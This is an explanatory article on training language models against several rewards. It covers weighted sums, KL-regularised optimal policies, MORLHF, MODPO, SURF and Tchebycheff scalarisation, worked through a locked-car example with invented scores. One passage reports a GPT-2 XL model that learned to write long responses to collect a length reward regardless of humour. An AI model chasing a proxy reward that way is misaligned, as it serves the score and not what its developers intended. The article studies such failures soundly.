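# Training on several rewards: separate models for fixed weights, or one model steered across the trade-offs

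## What does training on a weighted sum of rewards do?

Multi-objective alignment means training a language model towards several qualities that partly conflict. For example, an assistant that answers every question in full will sometimes help people do damage, but avoiding all risk of damage means refusing many innocent questions. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, name helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as qualities that trade off, and add that users want different trade-offs. The standard technique scores each response on every quality, multiplies the scores by chosen weights, adds them up and trains the model on the total. Each set of weights produces a separate model with a fixed compromise. Newer methods train a single model that takes the weights as an input, so that people can change the compromise after training. Most methods of both kinds use the same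 weighted sum.

### Objectives, reward models and weights

An objective is one quality that developers train the model for. A simple formula can measure some objectives, such as brevity. For helpfulness or harmlessness, developers usually need a reward model, a second trained network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to build one. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit the reward model so that the difference between its two scores predicts the choice. Equal scores mean even odds, a one-point lead means people prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means about 88%. With several objectives, people judge the pairs on each one separately. The BeaverTails dataset, which Zhou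 and colleagues use, contains separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness for the same answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the policy π is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt x, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y. Training shifts probability from some responses to others.

Each response has a list of rewards, r, with one number per objective. Developers can turn this list into a single number by linear scalarisation, which means choosing a vector w of non-negative weights that sum to one and taking the weighted sum w·r. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, a response that scores 2 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness gets a total of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7.

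Some results can be compared without weights. One result Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable results that no other achievable result dominates, so improving one objective from there makes another worse. If every weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is on the front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. If a weight is zero, the policy may not be on the front. Lee and colleagues note that training can then miss an improvement on the ignored objective, even one that would make no other objective worse.

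### The training objective and its solution

Developers rarely maximise the weighted reward alone. They start from a model that can already hold a conversation, the reference policy, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two policies give to the new policy's own responses: it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the new policy concentrates on responses that the old one rarely gave. The full objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

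E[w·r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

where E stands for the average over prompts and over the policy's responses, and β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away. Zhou and colleagues call this term crucial for two reasons. It keeps the responses varied, and it stops the policy from chasing high scores to the point where the text itself gets worse, a real danger when the scores come from an imperfect reward model.

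This problem has an exact solution:

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(w·r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_w is the best policy for the weights w, exp is the exponential function, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for a response by a factor that grows with the response's weighted reward, then rescales the result. If one response's weighted reward is β higher than another's, its odds against the other are about 2.7 times what they were under the reference policy. When β is small, modest differences in reward almost entirely determine which responses the policy favors, whereas a large β keeps the policy near the reference policy. A response with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under π_w.

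In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) rearranges terms to show that, for any policy π, the objective equals a constant minus β KL(π, π_w). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π_w is the only optimal policy. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know the distribution as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s for problems with KL costs, and, according to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently.

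Developers can't compute the formula directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Instead, they approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the reward models score them, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make higher-scoring responses more likely. The formula describes the model that perfect training would produce. With only three possible responses, the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

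### A worked example with three responses

Suppose someone asks how to open a locked car without the key. Response A gives full instructions. Response B refuses. Response C explains in general terms how a locksmith would do it and suggests calling one. On invented scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order, A gets (1, 0), B gets (0, 1) and C gets (0.75, 0.75). None of the three dominates another.

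Let w now be the weight on helpfulness, which leaves 1 − w for harmlessness. The weighted rewards are w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.75 for C. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the highest total, which is A when w exceeds 0.75, B when w is below 0.25, and C in between. Moving w from 0.7 to 0.3 therefore changes nothing, but moving it from 0.76 to 0.74 replaces full instructions with a referral to a locksmith. At exactly 0.75, A and C tie, and any mixture of the two is equally good. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, count both the ties and the jumps among the drawbacks of weighted sums, because the weights then do not determine a single result.

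A KL penalty removes both. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third and β = 0.25, the equal reference probabilities cancel, and each response's probability is proportional to exp(weighted reward / 0.25). The calculation for w = 0.75 follows.

| Response | Rewards | Weighted reward | Divided by β | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.75 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.468 |
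| B | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.063 |
| C | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.468 |

The exponentials add up to 42.89, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Expected helpfulness is 0.468 × 1 + 0.468 × 0.75, or about 0.82. Expected harmlessness is 0.063 × 1 + 0.468 × 0.75, or about 0.41.

The best policy still refuses one time in sixteen, even though refusal has by far the lowest total, because removing those refusals would raise the KL penalty by more than it raised the weighted reward. A policy that always gave C would have a weighted reward of 0.75, but its KL divergence from the reference is log 3, about 1.10, so the penalty would be 0.27, leaving 0.48. The reference policy has a weighted reward of 0.58 and no penalty. The policy in the table has a weighted reward of 0.72 and a penalty of 0.05, leaving 0.67.

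The same calculation at other weights gives these results:

| Weight on helpfulness | Best response without a KL penalty | Expected rewards with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0.92, 0.21) |
| 0.75 | A or C | (0.82, 0.41) |
| 0.5 | C | (0.64, 0.64) |
| 0.25 | B or C | (0.41, 0.82) |
| 0 | B | (0.21, 0.92) |

The policy now shifts gradually as the weights change, instead of switching abruptly, and β determines how far it shifts. With full weight on helpfulness and β = 1, the policy reaches only (0.74, 0.44), fairly close to the reference policy's (0.58, 0.58). At β = 0.05, it again gives A almost every time.

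In the middle row, where the weights are equal, the optimal policy earns (0.64, 0.64), but a policy that always gave C would earn (0.75, 0.75) and so dominate it. The guarantee about the Pareto front still holds, but it applies to each reward minus the same KL cost. Because the weights sum to one, the objective is also a weighted sum of these quantities, and no policy dominates the optimal one on them. Whether a result counts as Pareto-optimal can therefore depend on whether the KL cost is part of the score. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) includes the KL cost in each objective in its theory, and reports results both with and without it when testing a language model on summarisation.

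### What a weight means

Equal changes in the weight don't produce equal changes in helpfulness, so a weight of 0.75 doesn't mean "75% helpful". In the table, lowering w from 1 to 0.75 reduces expected helpfulness by 0.10, and lowering it from 0.75 to 0.5 reduces it by a further 0.18. Jiang and colleagues derive the general rule for two objectives and one-step choices like this one. Apart from a factor that depends only on the weight, the speed at which the result moves along the front as the weight changes is proportional to how much the difference between the two rewards varies across the policy's responses, and inversely proportional to β. If the two rewards differ by the same amount on most of the policy's responses, changing the weight has little effect. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, similarly warn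 engineers that doubling the reward for power may not double a power plant's output.

The effect of a weight also depends on the units of the reward, so a weight vector is meaningful only for the particular reward models it multiplies. If the helpfulness model scored out of ten instead of out of one, A would have rewards of (10, 0) and C would have (7.5, 0.75). At equal weights and without a KL penalty, A would then beat C by 5 to about 4.1, even though nobody's priorities had changed. For reward models fitted to human comparisons, the unit depends on how consistently people chose between responses, which is different from how much they care about the objective.

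### One policy for known weights, or a set for all of them

If developers know the weights before training and the weights won't change, the weighted sum is a single reward and ordinary reinforcement learning applies. Some researchers hold that one number can always express a goal, which Richard Sutton stated as the "reward hypothesis". Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) make the good point in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that even if such a number exists in principle, the people who train a system may not know it at the time. Their example is a public transport network that has to balance travel times against pollution, where the operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes daily. The right weights are clear on any given day, but working out a new plan every day may be infeasible, so the planner does better to prepare a set of plans in advance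 that includes an optimal one for any price.

Such a set, called a coverage set, contains, for every possible weight vector, at least one policy with the highest weighted value. Roijers and colleagues also see a use for it when nobody can state the weights, for instance because a committee has to decide and its members disagree. The members can look at what the policies achieve and choose among them, which is easier than weighing hypothetical trade-offs. Hayes and colleagues add that an engineer who fixes the weights beforehand is guessing both what the people who ought to decide would prefer and how the weights will affect the system's behaviour. They recommend methods that produce one policy when the preferences are fully known and unlikely to change, and methods that produce several otherwise.

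The idea of solving for the whole set at once goes back at least to 1982, when Douglas White extended the Bellman equations, the standard tool for finding the best course of action step by step, from single rewards to lists of rewards. White's equations solve for sets of undominated results instead of single numbers. Mifrani (2023), in *A Counterexample and a Corrective to the Vector Extension*, found a mistake in them. In a small problem with 64 possible policies, a full search gave six undominated results, while the equations gave thirteen, some of which no policy could achieve. The equations do hold when each action fully determines the next state. Writing text meets that condition, since adding a word to a sentence has only one outcome, but there are too many possible texts to solve the equations for a language model.

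Without a KL penalty, a coverage set in the locked-car example needs only three policies: always A, always B and always C. With the penalty, the ratio of A's probability to B's is exp((2w − 1) / 0.25), which changes whenever w changes. Each weight then has a different optimal policy, so an exact coverage set is infinite. A finite collection of separately trained models can include only some of these policies, but a single policy that takes the weights as an input could in principle represent them all. Kubo and colleagues aim for such policies to let a user come close to any point on the Pareto front by sweeping through the preferences.

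## Why do fixed weights lead to a family of separate models?

The reward weights w in a weighted sum matter only during training, when they help determine which responses the algorithm makes more likely. Training leaves a set of adjusted parameters, none of which represents w, so nobody can change the reward weights of a finished model.

In the locked-car example, with β = 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on helpfulness, the best policy gives full instructions 47% of the time and refuses 6% of the time. If a new operator puts a weight of only 0.25 on helpfulness, the best policy gives full instructions 6% of the time and refuses 47% of the time, but the model trained for the old weights still answers as before. Measured by the new operator's weighted reward minus the KL penalty, the old model scores 0.46 and the new best policy scores 0.67. The reference policy, which has had no training on these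 rewards, scores 0.58, so a model trained for the wrong weights can be worse than the model it started from.

The exact solution also tells us what it would take to get from the optimum for w to the optimum for new weights w′:

π_w′(y|x) ∝ π_w(y|x) × exp((w′ − w)·r(x, y) / β)

The correction depends on the rewards of every possible response, so developers normally have to train again with the reward models. They can save time by starting from the finished model, as long as they still measure the KL penalty from the original reference policy, but they end up with a second set of parameters. Zhou and colleagues also test best-of-n, which avoids the second run. The reference model writes n responses to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest weighted score. The weights can then change from one prompt to the next, but every answer requires generating n responses. At β = 0.5,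 best-of-n needed 64 responses per prompt to move as far from the reference policy as the trained models did. At β = 0.1, the required number was impractically large, and Zhou and colleagues stopped at 128.

### One training run for each weighting

The standard procedure is multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback, or MORLHF. Developers first train a reward model for each objective, which they do only once. They then choose a weight vector, train a policy on the weighted sum of rewards, save it, and repeat the process with the next weight vector. The resulting collection approximates the Pareto front, and anyone who wants a particular trade-off picks a model from it. According to Lee and colleagues, serving N preferences requires N training runs and N copies of the model.

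The separate models can share most of their parameters. To train a family of summarisation models, Jiang and colleagues freeze the original network and train only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each weighting. This saves storage and memory, but each adapter still requires its own training run.

Dropping reinforcement learning doesn't help with this either. Zhou and colleagues do so in MODPO, short for multi-objective direct preference optimisation. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that begins by rearranging the exact solution so that the reward is on the left:

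w·r(x, y) = β log(π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses. Any policy therefore implies a difference in reward between them. With a single objective, developers can adjust the policy until these differences predict which response people preferred. This is an ordinary classification problem on a fixed dataset, so the model doesn't have to write new responses during training.

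With two objectives, MODPO uses human comparisons for one, say helpfulness, and a reward model for the other. Let w be the weight on helpfulness, and let Δ mean the value for the response that people found more helpful minus the value for the other response. Subtracting the harmlessness part of the weighted sum and dividing by w leaves the difference in helpfulness that the policy implies:

Δr_help = (β / w) × Δ log(π / π_ref) − ((1 − w) / w) × Δr_harm

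Training adjusts π until this quantity predicts people's choices. Suppose one response is a point more helpful than another, but the harmlessness model scores it three points lower. At equal weights, the weighted difference is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. With β = 0.5, the ideal policy cuts the odds of the more helpful response to about a seventh of their value under the reference policy. At a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the weighted difference is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the ideal policy raises the same odds by about half. Training therefore pushes the policy in opposite directions at the two weights, even with the same data and reward model. Changing the weight changes the target for every pair in the dataset, so each new weight needs a new training run.

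MODPO took less than a third of MORLHF's GPU time per model in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but it does not reduce the number of models in the family. The researchers trained at six weights for harmlessness and helpfulness, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For long-form question answering, they used four weights for each pair of objectives.

### Counting the runs

A grid with steps of 0.1 divides ten equal portions of weight among the objectives. There are 11 ways to do this with two objectives, 66 with three and 286 with four. In general, dividing k portions among m objectives gives (k + m − 1)! / (k! (m − 1)!) weightings, and each requires a separate training run.

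| Objectives | Steps of 0.2 | Steps of 0.1 | Steps of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 3 | 21 | 66 | 231 |
| 4 | 56 | 286 | 1,771 |
| 5 | 126 | 1,001 | 10,626 |

Of the 286 weightings in the grid for four objectives, 202 give zero weight to at least one objective, so training runs with those weightings may miss improvements on that objective that wouldn't worsen the others.

Training also fixes the KL coefficient β. In the exact solution the weights appear only after division by β, so β works like one more weight, on staying close to the reference policy. Someone who wants the same trade-off but a model that stays closer to the reference policy, or moves further from it, has to train another one. Zhou and colleagues produce separate fronts for β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, using twelve models for each method on a single pair of objectives. They also treat low KL divergence as an extra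 objective when they compare MODPO with MORLHF, because a slightly higher reward may not justify a much larger move away from the starting model. Training all 66 weightings for three objectives at five values of β would take 330 runs.

### Why developers can't simply pick the right weights

Developers who knew the right weights would need to train only one model. But weights that look reasonable can produce a bad compromise, because their effect depends on the units of the rewards. In the locked-car example, with equal weights and no KL penalty, multiplying the helpfulness scores by any number above 3 replaces the referral with full instructions.

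Rescaling one reward changes both the trade-off and the strength of any KL penalty, even if w and β stay the same. Multiplying a reward by 4 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 4, so equal weights of 0.5 act like weights of 2 and 0.5 on the old scale. These give the same trade-off as 0.8 and 0.2, but they add up to 2.5 instead of 1. With a KL penalty, a β of 0.25 therefore has the effect that 0.1 had before, so the policy moves further from the reference.

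*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) reports what looks like a case of this. GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) was trained on a fixed weighted sum of two rewards: the score from a humour classifier, and the length of the response divided by 140, which could reach about 29. The model learned to write long responses, whether or not they were humorous. The paper blames the fixed weights. The scale of the length reward probably contributed too, though this is an inference from the experiment's settings, not the paper's conclusion. The experiment was run with only one random seed.

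He and Maghsudi's results with a larger model, Llama 2 7B, support the same conclusion. The fixed-weight model averaged −0.13 on harmlessness and 5.35 on length. Their own method, which keeps recalculating the weights during training and also produces a single compromise, averaged 0.44 and 3.14. They consider the second result better balanced, and many people would agree. But the fixed-weight model has the higher weighted sum whenever the weight on length is above about 0.21. At equal weights, for instance, it would score higher, and the poor balance would be due to the choice of weights and the units of the rewards.

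Developers can put rewards on a common scale, for example by dividing each one by how much it varies across the reference policy's responses. This prevents the crudest mistakes, but it doesn't determine how much a typical change in harmlessness is worth compared with a typical change in helpfulness.

### Even steps in the weights, uneven steps along the front

If nobody knows the right weights, developers can space them evenly, train a model for each, and let people choose among the models. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain why even spacing often gives a poor selection, even on fronts where weighted sums can reach every point. With a weight of w on the first reward and 1 − w on the second, losing one unit of the first is worthwhile only if it gains at least w / (1 − w) units of the second. On a smooth front, the best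 result is therefore at the point where the slope of the front matches this exchange rate.

Where the front is nearly straight, the exchange rate hardly changes over a long stretch, so a small change in the weight can move the result from one end of the stretch to the other. Around a sharp bend, the exchange rate changes a lot over a short distance, so a wide range of weights gives almost the same result. In the locked-car example without a KL penalty, which is an extreme case, eleven training runs at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would produce only three different policies.

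Jiang and colleagues quantify this observation. As w goes from 0 to 1, the result moves along the front, and its traversal speed, v(w), is the distance it covers per unit change in w. Adding up the speed from 0 to w gives the arc length s(w), the distance covered so far. Dividing that by the total length gives Φ(w) = s(w) / s(1), the fraction of the front covered. To get N + 1 evenly spaced results, developers can choose the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. A user could also ask for a position, such as 30% of the way along the front, and developers could look up the corresponding weight.

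For one-step choices, known as bandit problems, Jiang and colleagues' rule for this speed has an exact form:

v(w) = (1 / β) × √((1 − w)² + w²) × Var(r₁ − r₂)

Var is the variance of the difference between the two rewards over responses from the best policy for w. Both objectives include the same KL penalty, so it cancels in the difference between them.

The formula follows from two facts. First, raising w shifts probability towards responses on which r₁ exceeds r₂ by more. Under the exact solution, the average difference between the two rewards grows at a rate of Var / β, so the gain on the first objective and the loss on the second add up to Var / β. Second, the policy is already optimal for w, so a tiny step along the front leaves the weighted sum unchanged, and w times the gain equals (1 − w) times the loss. The gain is therefore (1 − w) × Var / β, and the loss is w × Var / β. The length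 of the step is the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives the formula above.

In the locked-car example with β = 0.25, the speed stays between about 0.93 and 1.20, so evenly spaced weights work reasonably well. With β = 0.05, the speed is 0.19 at w = 0.5, rises to 3.95 at w = 0.75 and falls to 0.13 at w = 1. The policy nearly always gives the referral at 0.5 and full instructions at 1, so the difference between the rewards hardly varies across its answers at either weight. At 0.75 it gives each about half the time, and a slight change in the weight shifts that split sharply. Six models trained for this example at β = 0.05 would be spaced as follows.

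| Weights on helpfulness | Distances between neighbouring results |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.23, 0.53, 0.07, 0.53, 0.23 |
| 0, 0.224, 0.315, 0.685, 0.776, 1 | 0.31, 0.32, 0.30, 0.32, 0.31 |

With evenly spaced weights, the two middle models are nearly duplicates, with large gaps on either side. The second row uses the weights that divide the arc into equal lengths.

### How SURF moves the weights

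For a language model, calculating the speed at every weight would require training the best policy at every weight, which developers want to avoid. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm, SURF (Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front), instead estimates the curve Φ during training. It starts with evenly spaced weights and briefly trains one model at each. It then measures the distances between neighbouring results, adds them up and draws a smooth rising curve through the totals. It reads off new weights at equal fractions of the curve, and each model continues training from its current parameters under its new weight before the cycle repeats.

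Half-trained models give unreliable measurements, so in the experiments each round moves the estimated curve only 30% of the way towards the latest measurement. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for two objectives, the error in the curve shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N². The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the front is smooth and that the result never stops moving along it.

Experiments on several problems compared SURF with evenly spaced weights, giving both the same training budget. In one, Deep Sea Treasure, an agent in a small grid world can collect a modest treasure nearby or travel longer for a more valuable one. With 16 evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring results was 17.16 times the smallest. SURF reduced this ratio to 1.45. It also roughly doubled the hypervolume, which is the size of the region between the results and a chosen reference point.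 Hypervolume grows as the results improve and cover more of the front.

How much SURF helps depends on the shape of the front. In Fishwood, where an agent divides its time between fishing and gathering wood, evenly spaced weights already gave a ratio of 1.75. SURF lowered it to 1.12, and the hypervolume was nearly the same for both methods.

The language-model test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. One reward model scored each summary's quality and another scored its faithfulness to the post. Jiang and colleagues first trained a shared starting model at equal weights for ten passes through the training data. For the comparison family, they then trained it for twelve more passes at each of six evenly spaced weights, with β fixed at 0.05. SURF started from the same runs after five of the twelve passes and adjusted the four middle weights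 once per pass for the remaining seven. Both families shared the two end models, at weights of 0 and 1.

The ratio of largest to smallest gap averaged 5.89 with even weights and 2.93 with SURF. The standard deviations were 1.15 and 5.35, so SURF's average is very uncertain. Jiang and colleagues explain that each ratio came from only 64 prompts and that a few unusually short or long gaps can change it a lot. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30, with much smaller spreads of 0.12 and 0.17, so SURF probably did improve the spacing for these models. But the spreads come from different batches of prompts, not from repeated training, so they don't show how much the results would change if the models were trained again. Hypervolume rose by only about 7%, which is less than the variation between batches.

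SURF still depends on reward scale. It measures distance in the reward models' units, so doubling one reward stretches the front in that direction and changes which results count as evenly spaced. Results that are equally far apart also may not seem equally different to readers.

SURF so far deals mainly with two objectives. With three or more, the front is usually a surface, which has no single path to measure along. Jiang, Sunder and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Pareto Steering for Multi-Task Speech LLMs*, adapt the idea to three objectives for users who can state their priorities before training. Their models transcribe speech, mark when each word ends and translate. They first train a specialist model for each task. Then they train a model for the user's priorities, repeatedly measuring how far its losses are from those of each specialist.

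If the user's priorities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the model's distances from the three specialists should make up 30%, 30% and 40% of their total. This puts the model closer to the specialists for the more important tasks. When one distance exceeds its share, the algorithm raises the weight on that task. For this request, the training weights moved a long way from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Across six requests, the average timing error was 39.2 milliseconds, compared with 46.6 when the stated priorities served as fixed weights, but the word error rate in transcription was 0.16 percentage points higher. These figures come from a single run per request.

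Both methods choose weights better than an even grid or a literal reading of the user's priorities, but they still train a separate model for each trade-off. The speech method needs a training run for every request, in addition to the three specialists. For the Reddit summaries, SURF produces six models, just as even weights do, and someone whose priorities fall between two of them has to use one of those two or train a seventh.

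## Which trade-offs can no weighted sum reach?

Training more models at more weights fills gaps between neighbouring results, but only on the part of the Pareto front that weighted sums can reach. A Pareto-optimal result may not maximise the weighted sum for any choice of weights. This depends on whether the model is allowed to choose its responses at random, and whether people care about its average behaviour or about each response.

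### The supporting-line argument

With two objectives, we can plot each policy as a point, with its expected helpfulness on the horizontal axis and its expected harmlessness on the vertical axis. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. To maximise the weighted sum, we slide this line outward until it is about to leave the achievable set. The last point it touches is the best policy for those weights. Changing the weights tilts the line, so it may touch a different point last. If the front has a dent, the line never touches the points inside it last, however we tilt it, because it always reaches at least one of the dent's two rims later. With three objectives, the line becomes a plane and the same argument holds.

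In the locked-car example, suppose that response C, the referral to a locksmith, is muddled and includes a detail that a thief could use, so its scores drop from (0.75, 0.75) to (0.4, 0.4). Response A, the full instructions, still scores (1, 0), and B, the refusal, scores (0, 1). Neither dominates C, since A is less harmless and B is less helpful. But C has a weighted reward of 0.4 at every weight, while the better of A and B always has at least 0.5, so no weights select C.

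Even with a KL penalty, no choice of weights makes C the most likely response when the reference probabilities are equal. With equal weights and β = 0.25, the best policy gives C 25% of the time, but only because the penalty keeps the policy near the reference. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.05, it gives C 6% of the time.

### Why randomising removes the dent

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that a fixed weighted sum "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts", meaning fronts with dents. This is correct, but it does not establish whether a language model's front has dents.

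A policy that chooses between A and B with equal probability has expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which beats C on both objectives. Other probabilities give the other points on the straight line from A to B, and that line is the whole Pareto front once we allow random choice. C is Pareto-optimal only among policies that always give the same response.

This is less obvious for tasks with many steps, where a policy chooses each action at random based only on the current state. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proves that the expected rewards such policies can achieve form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, at least when the numbers of states and actions are finite. According to the paper, researchers had believed for more than a decade that the shape was irregular. One of its two proofs uses how often a policy takes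 each action in each state. The achievable frequencies form a convex set, and expected reward is a weighted total of them. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum of the rewards. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that the policies that maximise a sum with only positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. Neither paper's result holds if every choice has to be deterministic.

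The front still has no dent when we add a KL penalty. When we mix two policies, the expected rewards of the mixture are the average of theirs, and its KL divergence from the reference is at most the average of theirs. So once the penalty is subtracted, the mixture does at least as well on every objective as the average of the two policies. Jiang and colleagues show the equivalent for tasks with many steps, provided that the policy visits every state often enough. Under that condition, sweeping the weights reaches the whole front, where each objective is again a reward minus the KL penalty.

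A non-convex relation between a network's parameters and its expected rewards can still produce a convex set of results. Lu, Wang and colleagues argue that the failure of weighted sums to reach some trade-offs is especially serious for language models because this relation is highly non-convex. But the problem that Jiang and colleagues analyse is also non-convex when written in terms of the policy's probabilities, and weighted sums still reach its whole front. Hayes and colleagues, whom Lu, Wang and colleagues cite for the failure of weighted sums, note that if policies may be random, a coverage set for weighted sums is enough to construct the entire Pareto front.

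A weighted sum can be a poor control even on a front without dents, because straight edges such as the line from A to B produce the same ties and jumps as in the original locked-car example. Lu, Herman and Yu think methods based on weighted sums find so few trade-offs in practice mainly because of this instability and because most algorithms tend to produce deterministic policies. They add a bonus for varied actions, which bends the front's straight edges outward so that each weight has its own result. In tests on four simulated robots, a policy that took the weights as an input earned more reward with the bonus than rival methods did without it, and varied less between training runs. A very large bonus reduced the final reward. In language-model training, the KL penalty already has the same effect as the bonus.

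### Networks too small to represent the mixture

The convexity results assume that the policy can be any probability distribution. A real network can represent only some distributions, so the set of reward combinations it can achieve may not be convex even if the full set is.

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) analyse a case of this in linear networks that predict several quantities from the same input. One shared layer feeds a separate output for each task, and the tasks compete for that layer if it has fewer units than there are tasks. With three tasks and a single unit, the achievable results form four curved surfaces, and a well-balanced result can lie in the valley where the surfaces meet, where no weighted sum of the losses selects it. Hu and colleagues derive a condition under which weighted sums reach the whole front, but argue that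 real tasks will seldom meet it.

They tested this on data from a robot arm, with three torques to predict. They fitted 100,000 networks, each with randomly drawn weights on the three losses. The results bunched near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, so nearly all the networks did well on only one or two tasks. Two other algorithms found balanced results in the empty middle. Instead of fixing the weights, they look for an update that improves all tasks at once.

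This evidence comes from a setting quite different from language models. The networks are linear, and the theory covers only shared layers with one unit or with one unit fewer than the number of tasks. The tasks also have separate outputs, so a wide enough network can achieve the best possible result on every task at once, and the trade-off vanishes. A language model's response has to be both helpful and harmless, and no increase in size removes the conflict between those goals. Hu and colleagues do show that limited capacity alone can prevent any weighted sum from reaching balanced results.

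They also propose picking one of two trained networks at random for each input. The expected losses are then an average of the two networks' losses, and the dent disappears again. Developers could do this with two fixed-weight language models. A steerable model would need only one set of parameters, because developers could draw the reward weights at random for each prompt.

### Good averages or good responses

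The coin toss beats C on average, but half of the people who ask get full instructions for opening a car that may not be theirs, and the other half get a refusal. Someone who wants every answer to be reasonably helpful and reasonably safe would prefer C.

Hayes and colleagues separate these cases with two criteria. Both use a utility function u, which turns a list of rewards into a single number for how satisfied the user is. Under scalarised expected returns (SER), we average the rewards and then apply u, which gives u(E[r]). Under expected scalarised returns (ESR), we apply u to each outcome and then average, which gives E[u(r)]. In their example, SER suits a commuter with a flexible employer, because early days make up for late ones and only the average journey matters. ESR suits a commuter whose employer fines every late arrival, because each journey matters.

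Suppose the user's satisfaction, u(r), equals the lower of the two scores, helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Policy | Expected rewards | Utility of the average (SER) | Average utility (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| A or B by a fair coin | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The coin toss is best under SER and worthless under ESR. A weighted sum scores it the same under both, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. For users who judge each response, randomising therefore doesn't make up for the trade-offs a weighted sum misses. It doesn't help where random choice is itself unacceptable, either. Hayes and colleagues mention patients, who would probably object if chance decided their medicine, and a dam whose policy has some probability of flooding a town by draining the reservoir.

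ESR is hard to optimise in many reinforcement learning problems because rewards arrive step by step. The standard equations require utility to split into a part for the past and a part for the future, and a curved function of the total reward doesn't split this way. Peng, Tian and Fain extend those equations in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* by tracking the time and the reward collected so far. A language model that is scored only once, on a complete response, avoids the difficulty because developers can compute u for each response and use it as an ordinary reward. In the example, the best policy gives C 71% of the time when the reward is the lower of the two scores and β = 0.25.

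### Tchebycheff scalarisation

The best-known formula that reaches into dents is Tchebycheff scalarisation. It starts from an ideal point z, which lists the best achievable value of each objective taken separately, usually plus a small margin. For weights λ, the aim is to minimise the largest weighted shortfall from that point:

max over i of λᵢ (zᵢ − rᵢ)

In the example, z is (1, 1) without the margin. At equal weights, A and B each fall short by 1 on one objective, for a value of 0.5. C falls short by 0.6 on both, for a value of 0.3, so C wins. Among the three single responses, it wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is between 0.375 and 0.625. Points with equal Tchebycheff values lie on a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, so the corner can reach a point inside a dent. *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024)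 restates the classical guarantee that a result is the best for some Tchebycheff weights if and only if no other result improves every objective at once.

The formula selects C only if it is applied to each response before averaging. The coin toss then gets 0.5 and C gets 0.3, and the lower value is better. If the formula is applied to average rewards instead, the coin toss gets 0.25 and still ranks ahead of C.

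Qiu and colleagues point out that Tchebycheff weights are also easier to use on straight edges. On the line from A to B, a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness selects the policy that gives A 70% of the time, whereas a weighted sum with the same weight selects the policy that always gives A.

The drawback is slow training. Only the objective with the largest shortfall affects each update, so the updates can swing back and forth between objectives. Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

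μ log Σᵢ exp(λᵢ (zᵢ − rᵢ) / μ)

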